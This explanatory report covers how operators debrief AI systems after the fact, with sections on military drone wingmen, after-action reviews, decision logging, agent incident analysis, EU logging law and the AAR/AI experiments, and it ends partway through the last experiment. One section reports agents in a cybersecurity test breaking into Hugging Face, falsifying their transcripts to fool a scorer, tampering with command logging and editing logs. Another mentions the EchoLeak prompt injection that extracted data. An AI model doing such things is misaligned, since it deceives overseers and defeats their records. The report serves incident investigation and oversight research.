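# Debriefing an AI System: How Operators Can Question Its Decisions After the Fact

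## What a debriefing with an AI system is for

Debriefing an AI system means reviewing something it did to work out what happened and why. It is mostly for operators, the people who run, supervise or answer for a system in use, and who may know nothing about machine learning. The system might be a program that scores loan applications, a robot that plans its own route, or a language-model agent that writes and runs code. A debriefing is a structured session modeled on older practices among soldiers, pilots and medical teams, especially the US Army's after-action review. When a person made the decision, the usual way to find out why is to ask them. An AI system may be unable to answer questions, or it may give a fluent answer that is wrong.

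The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes an October 2026 flight in which an F-22 pilot gave one of the aircraft broad tactical instructions and its onboard software worked out the manoeuvres. A pilot who gives orders at that level does not know in advance how the aircraft will carry them out, so the question "why did it do that?" is bound to come up after landing. It will come up often, because the Air Force has ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

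Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the unit that is working out how to use these uncrewed aircraft. At a panel in February, published as the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Jensen said that pilots debriefing a human wingman ask why the wingman did a certain thing at a certain time, and keep asking why until they reach an error of perception, decision or execution. After demonstrations of the aircraft's software, engineers had instead been looking through code and results, which Jensen's unit soon concluded would never work in a pilot debrief. "We can't have the dude in the corner searching through the code," Jensen said, as Pflughoeft reported in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Jensen wanted to talk to a large language model that would explain what the software did at a given time and place, and why. Colonel Timothy Helfrich,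 who runs the acquisition programme, counted the means of debriefing as part of the weapon system, alongside the aircraft and its software.

A first attempt came in July, when Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Jensen's unit a prototype called ARCADE. It takes in the mission plan and flight data and answers pilots' questions about them. The developers want pilots to be able to question the data as if the aircraft's own pilot were in the room. They concede that pilots could find the answers in the raw data themselves, but a debriefing can raise dozens of questions and the tool saves time. They also say that hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, is an obstacle to trust.

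Unlike a human wingman, the language model in such a tool did not fly in the mission. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes the research that ARCADE grew out of, in which a person and an AI agent build a house together in the video game Minecraft. The language model in that tool receives a written description of the mission and the agents, plus a time-stamped log of events, and answers from those files. It does not see the video that the player is watching. Any reason it gives is therefore its interpretation of another system's records, though that interpretation may be a good one.

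### Why explain after the event

A system that explained itself while it worked would give the operator a chance to intervene, so it may seem unreasonable to wait until afterward. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the National Academies in the United States, distinguishes "display transparency" from "explainability". Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of what a system is doing. Explainability, which the committee describes as backward-looking, gives information about the logic or factors behind an action.

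The main argument for questioning a system after the fact comes from Christopher Miller, who studies how people work with automation. People usually bring in automation because they have more to do than they can attend to, but following what it is doing, and why, also takes attention. Miller therefore argued in *Delegation and transparency* (2014) that people in most circumstances cannot be aware of everything the automation does and still get a lighter workload. Miller's solution at the time was delegation, in which operator and system start from an agreed task and that agreement determines what the system needs to report. Miller later concluded that much of the explaining can move out of the busy period, into training and planning beforehand and debriefing afterwards.

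One of Miller's examples is a reconnaissance flight. The plan gives the aircraft an hour to reach the area and an hour to search it. The aircraft then stays to monitor if it has found a target and leaves if it has not. Forty-five minutes in, without any radio contact, the supervisor knows roughly where the aircraft is, why it is going to the area and what it will do next. If a one-word report of "monitoring" arrives after two hours, the supervisor can infer that the search found something. The plan may have gone wrong in the meantime, though, and without a report the supervisor would not know.

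Air Force officers give the premise some support. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey said in December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in real time, and warned of "drowning people in the data", as Trevithick reported. Helfrich told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that pilots trying out the control tablet wanted every piece of information about the uncrewed aircraft at first, but asked to see less after watching it perform hundreds of times in simulation. This is what one would expect if Miller's argument is right, but the anecdote doesn't show whether the pilots had come to understand the aircraft or had simply stopped worrying about it.

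The National Academies committee sets out a serious case for the other side. Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, argues that systems that learn will make real-time displays more important, since what an operator learned about the system last month may no longer hold. The workload premise is also weaker than it sounds. The committee cites one study in which showing the system's uncertainty added to workload, and several in which people reported no extra workload as transparency increased. Miller replies that such experiments have rarely studied people who are truly overloaded, and have relied on coarse self-ratings. His criticism is fair, but it leaves the premise untested for overloaded operators, the people for whom it matters most.

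The committee thinks that in fast-moving operations, decisions will depend mainly on real-time displays, while explanations will mostly improve the operator's understanding for next time. This division seems sensible, since a pilot needs to see at once that the wingman is turning but can usually wait to learn why.

The drawback of waiting for a debriefing is that nobody can intervene any more. If an uncrewed aircraft misjudges a boundary and heads into airspace that another aircraft is using, even an excellent explanation two hours later is too late to help anyone in the air. A test pilot describes a mild version of this problem in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published in September 2026. On an early live flight, the software had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area and choose its own turns. It made an inappropriate turn, so the pilot sent the aircraft onto a heading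 the team had planned beforehand, to lower the risk of a collision. The pilot didn't need an explanation to do this, but did need the prepared heading and a working override, and a debriefing can't replace either.

### The cycle from briefing to debriefing

If explanation is moved out of the task, it needs a definite place elsewhere. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle that starts with training, where operators learn what the system is for and how its designers meant it to work. Briefing, task and debriefing then repeat for as long as the operator works with the system. The briefing covers how the system will approach the day's job and what the conditions imply for it. During the task, short reports can be enough because the operator can infer the rest. The debriefing returns to particular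 moments and corrects whatever the operator misunderstood.

Their test case is a system for stopping small drones. It ranks courses of action for the operator but gives no reason when one is unavailable. Under some conditions it may also act without the operator's approval, which confuses operators who do not know those conditions. A briefing could list them, but only a debriefing could establish which ones held when the system took a particular action.

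The US Navy tested the first half of such a loop in September 2026. Its staff wrote a mission plan setting out what an uncrewed aircraft should do and when, sent it to the aircraft and watched the aircraft carry it out, as Ceder reported in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (2026). A plan in that form is also useful after landing because it gives the debriefing something definite to compare the flight with.

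How much each phase contributes is an open question. Barber and colleagues proposed an experiment that would withhold explanatory information from one phase at a time, but they reported no results.

Frequent software changes can make the lessons of a debriefing out of date. Jensen told the Air & Space Forces Association panel of a hope to fly, debrief, send the software's maker a fix and have a new version the next morning. Helfrich said that one of the aircraft had just switched from one company's mission software to another's mid-flight. Such quick changes can help fix faults, but a pilot who learned on Monday how the aircraft picks its turns may be wrong about it by Tuesday, and more confident than before. The next briefing has to cover what changed so that the pilot doesn't rely on outdated lessons from the last debriefing.

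### Three purposes, three kinds of evidence

For pilots, the goal of a debriefing is to improve future performance, as former fighter pilot Ray O'Mara says in *CCA and Pilots*, a September 2025 podcast from the Mitchell Institute. When an AI system is involved, either the operator or the system may need improving, and after an accident people will also want to know who was responsible.

One purpose of a debriefing is to improve the operator's mental model, the picture of how the system works that the operator uses to predict what it will do. Gu and colleagues imagine a player who, watching the replay, sees the AI agent still chopping wood although the player already has enough for the whole house. The player asks which phase of its program the agent was in. The agent moves between phases as the house reaches set percentages of completion, so the player may learn that it was following its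 program for that stage. In that case nothing is broken, and the player can plan around the behavior in the next round. The debriefing has served this purpose if the operator can now predict the agent better. A rough explanation may be enough, provided it is right about the cases the operator will meet.

Finding faults requires precise evidence about the system. In April 2026 one of the Air Force's prototype wingmen crashed, and the president of its manufacturer traced the cause to a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The programme separates the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely from the software that makes tactical choices, and an autopilot is presumably part of the flight software. A debriefing tool that covered only the tactical software could have produced a detailed account of that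 flight that left out the cause of the crash. Engineers need to know the component and the software version, and preferably how to reproduce the fault, but it matters very little whether a pilot could follow their account.

It is often unclear at the start of a session which of these jobs is needed. The test pilot in War on the Rocks points out that such software can behave correctly but unexpectedly. When part of a patrol area becomes unavailable, for instance, it may cut the corner where a human would fly along the new boundary. The pilot says no existing guidance teaches operators to judge whether a surprising system is "smart or broken". A surprise shows only that the system's behaviour didn't match the operator's expectations, so someone still has to decide which of the two to correct.

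An inquiry into responsibility has to establish what people did and what they could have known. It needs the order the operator gave, the limits that others had set, what the display showed at the time, whether there was time to take over, and who approved the software. It also needs the technical cause, but that alone does not settle who is responsible. An explanation that analysts put together afterwards can mislead an inquiry because it contains things that nobody in the cockpit could have seen. The same pilot wants written guidance on what operators are responsible for as conditions change, and expects that without it they will have no reason to take responsibility for these systems. Assigning responsibility also conflicts in practice with the first purpose, because operators who expect blame have good reason to keep quiet about what they misunderstood.

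### Convincing, true and useful

In a debriefing, an explanation is a statement or display that someone offers as the reason for a system's decision. The decision logic is whichever rules, learned weights, goals, inputs and context determined the system's action. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually drove the decision, whether or not it sounds convincing.

In a constructed example, an uncrewed aircraft on patrol turns for home twenty minutes early. The pilot in charge asks why, and a debriefing tool replies that an unknown aircraft had appeared ahead and that the day's rules required keeping a distance from unknown aircraft. The log does show an unknown aircraft, and the plan does contain the rule, so the pilot accepts the explanation. Then an engineer reruns the recorded flight with the unknown aircraft deleted, and the uncrewed aircraft still turns for home at the same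 moment. When the engineer corrects a faulty fuel reading instead, it continues its patrol. The faulty reading had caused the early return, so the tool's explanation of the decision was false, even though it was convincing and every fact in it was accurate.

Suppose the tool had replied that the return branch overtook the patrol branch when the reserve term in the cost function crossed its threshold. This is true, and an engineer would know to check the fuel reading, but the pilot would not understand the decision any better. The tool could have helped both of them by replying that the aircraft turns for home when its fuel estimate falls to a set reserve, and that the estimate was too low.

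The false reply does harm on all three counts. It leads the pilot to expect early turns only near unknown aircraft, when they could happen anywhere. It leads the engineers to examine a rule that works. If the early turn left another crew exposed, an inquiry might blame whoever wrote that rule.

The danger also arises outside invented cases. Gu and colleagues cite a user study by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues in which a language model explained a robot's behaviour from its log files. Its explanations were clear but not consistently accurate. A listener's confidence is a poor check on accuracy. The National Academies committee cites research in which explanations led people to rely too heavily on a system, even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. The committee adds that people may trust a system that talks "like a pilot" as they would trust a pilot, whatever the content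 of its explanation. ARCADE's developers complain that commercial language models do not use the language of Air Force pilots. They have good reason to fix that, since pilots need answers they can follow, but the fix will probably also make the tool's wrong answers more persuasive.

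## Recording what the session will need

In the example of the uncrewed aircraft that turned for home early, the engineer found the cause by correcting a fuel reading and rerunning the flight. That worked only because the aircraft had saved the reading it acted on and somebody had kept a working copy of the software. If the only record had been the true fuel level, measured after landing, the early return would have looked like a fault in the decision logic. Engineers decide what a system saves long before anyone asks why it did something, and a debriefing can rarely recover what they left out.

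### What to save

Each item in a good record answers a different question, and the last three apply only to language-model agents.

| What to save | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the system received them | Was the decision wrong, or only the information behind it? |
| Internal state or selected rule | Which mode, phase or rule produced the action? |
| Options considered and their scores | Why this and not that? Was it a close call? |
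| Software and model version | Would the system in use today do the same? |
| Settings and random seed (the number that fixes a program's "random" choices) | Was the action typical, or partly chance? |
| Operator's actions and displays | What did the operator order, see and have time to do? |
| Synchronised time | Which came first? |
| Full transcript of the agent's run | What had the model read and written before it acted? |
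| Tool results | Did the agent misread a result, or did the tool return a bad one? |
| Snapshot of the files, before and after | What could the agent have found, and what did it change? |

The record has to hold the input values that reached the system, after any conversion or filling of gaps. It is easy to save the original values instead. Suppose a bank's scoring system refuses a loan to someone who earns £40,000. The customer database holds the right figure, but a failed lookup passed the system a zero. An analyst who works from the database will conclude that the system gives income too little weight, when it never received the correct figure.

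The options a system considered, and their scores, disappear fastest. A route planner may compare thousands of routes in a second and keep only the best one. Saving all of them is often impractical, but saving the top few with their scores would help answer many "why not that?" questions. These records won't help when an operator asks about a route the planner never generated. A language model usually has no scored list of actions to save, only whatever alternatives it wrote about.

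The log has to record the software version with each decision. If an aircraft switches software mid-flight, as one of Helfrich's did, a single version number for the whole flight will be wrong for part of it. Mismatched clocks can also make the logs misleading. If an aircraft's clock runs two seconds ahead of the pilot's tablet, a warning that came one second before the pilot took over will appear in the logs one second after, and an inquiry might conclude that the pilot took over for no reason.

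### From flight recorders to the "ethical black box"

Aviation has been recording for this purpose since 1958, when larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders, according to the short history in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early recorders logged navigation data, the position of the aircraft's control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Modern ones log more than 1,000 values, including the heading, speed and altitude selected on the autopilot, so an investigator can compare what the crew asked for with what the aircraft did. The crew's reasons have to come from other sources, such as the cockpit voice recording or the pilots.

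The ethical black box is a proposed equivalent for social robots, which interact with people. Its inventors call it ethical because they consider it irresponsible to deploy such robots without one. In the draft standard, the device stores sensor readings, the commands sent to the motors, the positions the motors reached and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. Each entry has both the robot's time and the recorder's, in case the two clocks differ. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so someone has to copy the record soon after an incident.

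The draft is weakest on why the robot made a decision, which is the question that matters most in a debriefing. The robot's operational record must include only the time and some bookkeeping fields. The field for "robot decision code and reason" is optional, and there is no dedicated field for the robot's software version. Presumably so much is optional so that the format can suit very different robots, but a manufacturer could comply with it and still record nothing that explains a decision.

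The earlier *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) is more optimistic, holding that a record of a robot's internal states just before an accident would let an investigator discover exactly why it decided wrongly. This is plausible for a robot whose rules people wrote, because each state corresponds to a rule or a comparison that an engineer can look up. A large neural network's internal state is a mass of numbers, so saving it preserves evidence for specialists but doesn't explain anything by itself. The paper leaves open which data to record, how often and over what period.

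### Logging events and logging at intervals

A recorder can write an entry whenever something happens, such as a new order or a change of mode, or it can take readings at fixed intervals. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), also about the ethical black box, proposes doing both. The recorder would sample the robot's joint positions and network connection periodically, and store the AI's high-level decisions as they occur.

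*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident that shows the strengths and limits of recording at fixed intervals. One volunteer wore an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps the arms lift, and its recorder logged 12 values once a second. The volunteers acted out a scuffle in a warehouse. The wearer then went back to work alone and ended up on the floor, apparently hit by a falling box. Two investigators who knew nothing of the scenario then interviewed everyone and read the log.

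They explained the fall with high confidence. Every value had dropped to zero at that moment, which meant that the exoskeleton had lost power, and this matched the wearer's report that the arm would not respond. They could identify the power failure without anyone having defined it as an event in advance. If the log had contained only events, it might have stopped there, and an investigator could have mistaken the gap for a period when nothing happened.

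The investigators found the scuffle harder to explain. A co-worker had fallen, and they could not tell whether the wearer had pushed him or he had tripped. The log showed no arm movement, but they had little confidence in that evidence because an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensors' data out of the log. Even working sensors might have missed a push, since it can begin and end between two readings a second apart.

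Event logging catches brief decisions, but only of the kinds the designers thought to include. Recording at fixed intervals catches events they didn't anticipate, provided those events last long enough. A well-designed recorder uses both and adds a regular "still running" entry, so that a gap in the event log means that nothing happened. The exoskeleton test is only modest evidence for this, because it was a single staged case in which the organisers had planned the power cut.

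### What investigators need from an agent

The reason for a language-model agent's decision often lies outside the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer-support agent that normally looks up a person's past orders. Sometimes a limit on how often it can query the order system blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. An operator who saw only the reply might think the agent had ignored the customer's history. The order system's error message would show that the agent never received it.

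Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, include the model's training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent observed, understood, decided or carried out. These resemble the errors of perception, decision and execution that Jensen's pilots look for in a human wingman, but Ezell and colleagues use the labels to sort visible failures and do not assume that agents think as people do.

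The groups are meant to be used together. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the text is a contextual factor, the scaffolding's failure to filter it is a system factor, and the agent's failure to distinguish that text from the user's request is a cognitive error. Each of the three calls for a different repair.

To find out which causes apply, investigators need three kinds of information:

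- **Activity logs** cover the inputs and outputs of every component, as well as those of the model. A filter may have removed something before the model saw it. The logs should include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.
- **System documentation and access** means the exact version, a history of changes, the settings and, in serious cases, access to the model itself.
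- **Tool information** includes each tool's version, permissions and errors, and its state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some of this never reaches the transcript. Screenshots of a browser won't show that the user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

Much of this material is private, so the framework separates what goes into an incident report from what the developer keeps for investigators who ask. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. Operators who might want to debrief an agent two months later would have to save their own copy.

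The framework remains a proposal. Its main case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to extract confidential data. The researchers had only public information, so they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a trusted request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They list the logs that would help, but without those logs they could not test whether the list is sufficient. They also accept that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its actions.

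### Reading a record and running it again

A readable record is enough to see what happened, but counterfactual experiments need a runnable one, so that investigators can put the system back in the same position, change something, and see whether it acts differently. A runnable record requires more material. Ezell and colleagues mark two items as useful mainly for reconstruction: access to the model, and configuration details such as the seed and the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). Investigators also need the same model version and software environment.

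For a planner that runs on its own computer, all this may be enough to reproduce a decision exactly. Engineers can check by running the record unchanged. If the planner chooses something else, the record is missing something that mattered. A language model's decision is harder to reproduce exactly, because a company's servers may handle many customers' requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change the output even when the seed is the same. It is then more practical to ask how often the model acts in a given way from that point.

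Outside services add a problem that better logging cannot fully solve. Suppose an agent booked the wrong hotel on Monday. By Thursday the prices and vacancies have changed, and repeating the agent's last step would book another room. If the agent emailed the hotel, the receptionist may not give the same answer twice. Engineers can get around some of this by saving every reply and playing it back, but that works only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If it asks about a different hotel, there is no saved reply, and the engineers have to invent one, consult the live service or stop.

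This limits counterfactual experiments in particular, because they test whether the agent might do something different. A replay can still show what the agent would have done next at the moment in question, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened after that.

### False records and a missing model

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board. Few debriefings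 will have this much material, and even this record had serious defects.

At least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, contained records the agents had falsified. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, and they wanted to fool it. They found a way to tamper with the software that carried out their commands, so that a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

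Protecting the stored transcript would not have prevented this, because the successful method changed the results before they were recorded. Some agents also edited log files they could reach, but this achieved nothing because the transcripts did not come from those files. To guard against altered results, an operator needs a second record from a machine the agent cannot control, such as the log of the service it contacted.

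In a similar comparison, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts included a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some gaps came from resets of the agents' computing environments, which had wiped recent activity. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed approximate times and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

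Investigators could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. There may have been good security reasons for that, but it left investigators with only the record. They could not ask the model follow-up questions or test whether it would act the same way again. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to question its models after intrusions of its own that year. Organisations that expect to debrief a model should decide in advance how investigators can safely access it once it is out of service.

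The transcripts were difficult even to read, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using an estimated $400,000 of computing credits. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR says the work would have been infeasible in the time available without the agents, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors.

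### Legal duties in the European Union

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. It does not specifically require logs to include the options considered or the random seed, so a log could meet the legal standard and still be of little use for explaining a decision.

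Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of Article 19. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system must come in a form that lets those people understand its limits and interpret its output correctly, according to the Commission's text of *Article 14*.

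None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the date that applies to them are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

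## Running the session

Even when a good record shows what a system did, people still have to meet, agree on what surprised them and work out why it happened. Many organisations already do this for human decisions with the after-action review, and researchers have adapted the method for AI systems. In the best test so far, the adapted version helped people find about three times as many of a system's faults, although they still missed most of them.

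### The after-action review

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to replace the critique, in which a senior leader lectured soldiers on their performance, usually in a negative tone. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing for radiologists, the Army had come to see these lectures as counterproductive. The review drew on the work of the Army's Second World War historians, who had interviewed soldiers straight after battles. In a review, the leader asks open questions, and the soldiers work out for themselves what happened and why.

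At the Army's National Training Center, units fight simulated desert battles for two weeks against a resident enemy force. The first reviews there kept to the old habit of holding a post-mortem on a unit's failings, and they did not bring the improvement the staff expected, according to The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*.

In an after-action review, participants ask what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why the two differed, and what they can learn. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a survey of methods that hospitals might borrow from other dangerous work, gives examples of how facilitators prompt answers. They may say "talk me through it", or show a photograph and ask what is going on. The full Army version covers the commander's intent, and sometimes the enemy commander's, before events. This gives the group a standard to compare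 events with before anyone argues about the outcome.

The facilitator keeps the discussion away from irrelevant detail, brings in people who have said little, and makes sure the session ends with specific goals, but shouldn't supply the answers. That is hard for someone who thinks they already know the cause. In a debriefing about an AI system, that person is often the engineer, so it is better if somebody else leads.

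The rule against blame matters because people who think an assessment could count against them become defensive and share less, according to research cited in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013). A firefighter in one survey valued after-action reviews as a chance to speak "without retribution". An operator who overrode a system that was right, or trusted one that was wrong, needs the same assurance. If the organisation also has to establish who was responsible, it should hold a separate inquiry and tell people beforehand whether the inquiry will see the debriefing notes.

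### How well debriefings work for people

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 people or teams. On average, those who debriefed outperformed those who did not by 0.67 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a session that took about 18 minutes. Leaving out three unusually large results reduced the difference to 0.54.

The 25% improvement reported as the main result appears to be a difference in percentile rank. An average performer who had debriefed would rank at about the 75th percentile of the comparison group, instead of the 50th. The figure doesn't mean that scores rose by a quarter.

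A later meta-analysis of 61 studies, by Keiser and Arthur, found an average effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz (2022). This is not strictly comparable with the earlier average, because Keiser and Arthur looked at attitudes and knowledge as well as performance, while the earlier analysis counted only performance. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child-welfare agencies, reports which features mattered in the later analysis, and some of those results differ from the earlier findings.

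| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur, as QIC-WD reports them |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | 0.75 with one; 0.25 without, from only two samples | Individuals did better with an expert leading; teams did better leading themselves |
| Structure | 0.69 when high, 0.54 when moderate; 0.32 with none, from only one sample | Made no important difference |
| Video or other records | 0.66 with audio-visual or computer aids, 0.62 without | Objective records helped, though less so when an expert led an individual's review |
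| Length | No clear relationship | Sessions over 20 minutes suited individuals better than teams |

The later analysis is probably the better guide to both facilitation and structure, because the earlier figures for sessions without a facilitator or without a structure come from very few samples. For a single operator reviewing an AI system, the later analysis suggests having an expert lead the session. The expert could be an experienced pilot or nurse who knows the task well, and need not have built the software.

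When a team debriefed to improve as a team, the effect was 1.20 if researchers measured the team's performance and 0.41 if they measured individual members' performance. The larger figure is somewhat suspect because two of the three outliers were among the team measurements, and without those two it falls to 0.55. It still makes sense to decide in advance whose performance a debriefing should improve, and then to measure that.

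The evidence is also stronger for training than for daily work. Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from simulations, and the six from real settings gave a somewhat smaller effect of 0.56. Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some teams that debriefed might have done better anyway.

### What doesn't carry over to a machine

These studies measured how much people improved after reviewing their own performance. Debriefing an AI system may teach the operator a great deal, but the system will probably make the same decision in the same situation again unless someone changes its software, settings or instructions. The meta-analyses therefore give no reason to expect the system to improve, and they did not test whether debriefing helps people predict what an AI system will do.

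The AI system can't give a witness account the way a soldier can, for instance by explaining that a ridge hid the enemy vehicle. The group therefore has to treat any answer it comes up with to "why?" as a hypothesis for someone to test.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count a session as a debriefing only if participants do some of the working out, and they excluded sessions in which people merely received feedback. Software can now write a plausible explanation in seconds, but giving it to an operator to read would not meet their definition, and their results provide no evidence in favour of doing so.

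The rule against blame still matters when an AI system made the decision, because the people around it have careers to protect. The operator may worry about having trusted the system too much, and the engineer may worry about a fault that the company will have to fix. Unless the rule covers both of them, each will have a reason to prefer whichever explanation clears them.

### After-Action Review for AI

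Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the Army's method into After-Action Review for AI, a procedure for judging whether, and in what circumstances, to rely on an AI system. The Army's version helps a team to share what it has learned, whereas this one is for an individual assessor working with a facilitator. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, set out seven steps:

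1. **Define the rules.** The facilitator explains the situation and how the session will work.
2. **Explain the system's objectives.** The assessor learns what the system is trying to achieve.
3. **Ask what should happen.** The assessor answers before watching the next part of the replay.
4. **Ask what happened.** The assessor watches and describes the events.
5. **Ask why.** The assessor first gives their own account and notes on a card anything good, bad or interesting. Only then does the facilitator show the system's explanation, and the assessor talks through it.
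6. **Draw a lesson from this decision.** Would the assessor let the system make such decisions on their behalf, and what would they change?
7. **Draw lessons from the whole session.** The assessor considers what went well, what went badly and what to do differently.

The facilitator repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision.

In step 3, "What should happen?" can mean what the system will do or what it ought to do. An operator might correctly predict that a cautious robot will stop but think it ought to keep going. This operator understands the robot and disagrees with it. Another, who expects the robot to keep going and is surprised when it stops, has misunderstood it. Asking for only one answer doesn't distinguish disagreement from misunderstanding, so it is better to ask both questions.

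### Testing the procedure on a strategy game

The Oregon State researchers tried the procedure on a simplified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in which two AI players fight along two lanes. In each round, a player spends money on buildings that produce three types of troops, each strong against one type and weak against another. The troops then march and fight without further orders. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's two bases. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

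The AI player that participants assessed chooses its purchases by looking ahead. It ranks the options, keeps the most promising, predicts how the opponent will respond and works out the resulting board. It repeats this for one more round, estimates its chance of winning from each position and works backwards to choose a purchase. Neural networks do the ranking, predicting and estimating, and any of them can be wrong.

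The explanation was a diagram of part of this search, so it came from the process that chose the purchase. This makes these studies a favourable case. They don't show how well the procedure protects people from a convincing but false explanation.

The first study had 11 students, who were all familiar with strategy games but had taken no classes in AI. In sessions of up to two hours, they spent about 30 minutes on the briefing, 50 on the AI's decisions and 25 on closing questions. They had time to stop only at about every third round. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised and logical, while one felt that gaming experience alone was enough to understand the AI. Every student gave a reasoned judgement of the AI's play at least once.

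This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers analysed the kinds of thinking the students did, not whether their conclusions were right. Several students became sure, wrongly, that the AI had a long-term plan, such as destroying the enemy's lower base, when it looked only two rounds ahead. Anyone who believed in that plan might be surprised when the AI changed course. A facilitator could reduce this risk in step 2 by explaining how far ahead the system looks and what it remembers from one decision to the next.

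Some students also found the questions repetitive. The researchers suggested letting people choose which decisions to stop at, which would save effort. But people would probably pick decisions that surprised them and pass over bad ones that looked normal.

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a second study, with 22 participants, that compared two explanations of the same AI player. One showed the options with a score for each. The other also showed the AI's predictions of the opponent's response and the resulting board. Participants had four minutes to write their predictions for each decision. After the replay, they had two minutes to study the explanation and four to answer questions. They needed a code from the researcher to open the explanation, so nobody could look at it early.

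Participants who saw the fuller explanation made 48 statements that drew on it, compared with 20 from those who saw only scores. Their criticisms were also more useful. People who saw only scores complained about strategy, asking for instance why the AI had not spent all its money. Such complaints may just reflect a different style of play. Some of those who saw the AI's expectations could point to a particular prediction that had turned out wrong, which an engineer can investigate directly.

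Of the 21 participants with usable screen recordings, 10 never expanded or rearranged the diagram, so they saw only its default view. Among the 15 who answered workload questions, those with the fuller explanation reported less mental effort but more frustration. These differences could easily be due to chance because the group was so small.

### Did it help people find faults?

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken an AI class. The researchers flipped a coin to decide who would use the AAR/AI procedure. They told everyone that the AI player would lose and asked them to find problems in its actions.

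At two points in the game, both groups wrote down what they thought the AI would do, watched its move and then searched the same diagram for problems. The 33 people using the procedure also had to write why they thought the AI had acted as it did and what they would change. They could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The other 32 could search however they liked.

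The diagrams contained ten known faults. All came from the AI's own errors, but the researchers exaggerated some that people had rarely noticed in trial runs. In one fault, the AI gave itself a 0.1% chance of winning after one purchase and more than 99% after a very similar one. In another, it predicted that a building would produce two soldiers in a round when the rules allow only one.

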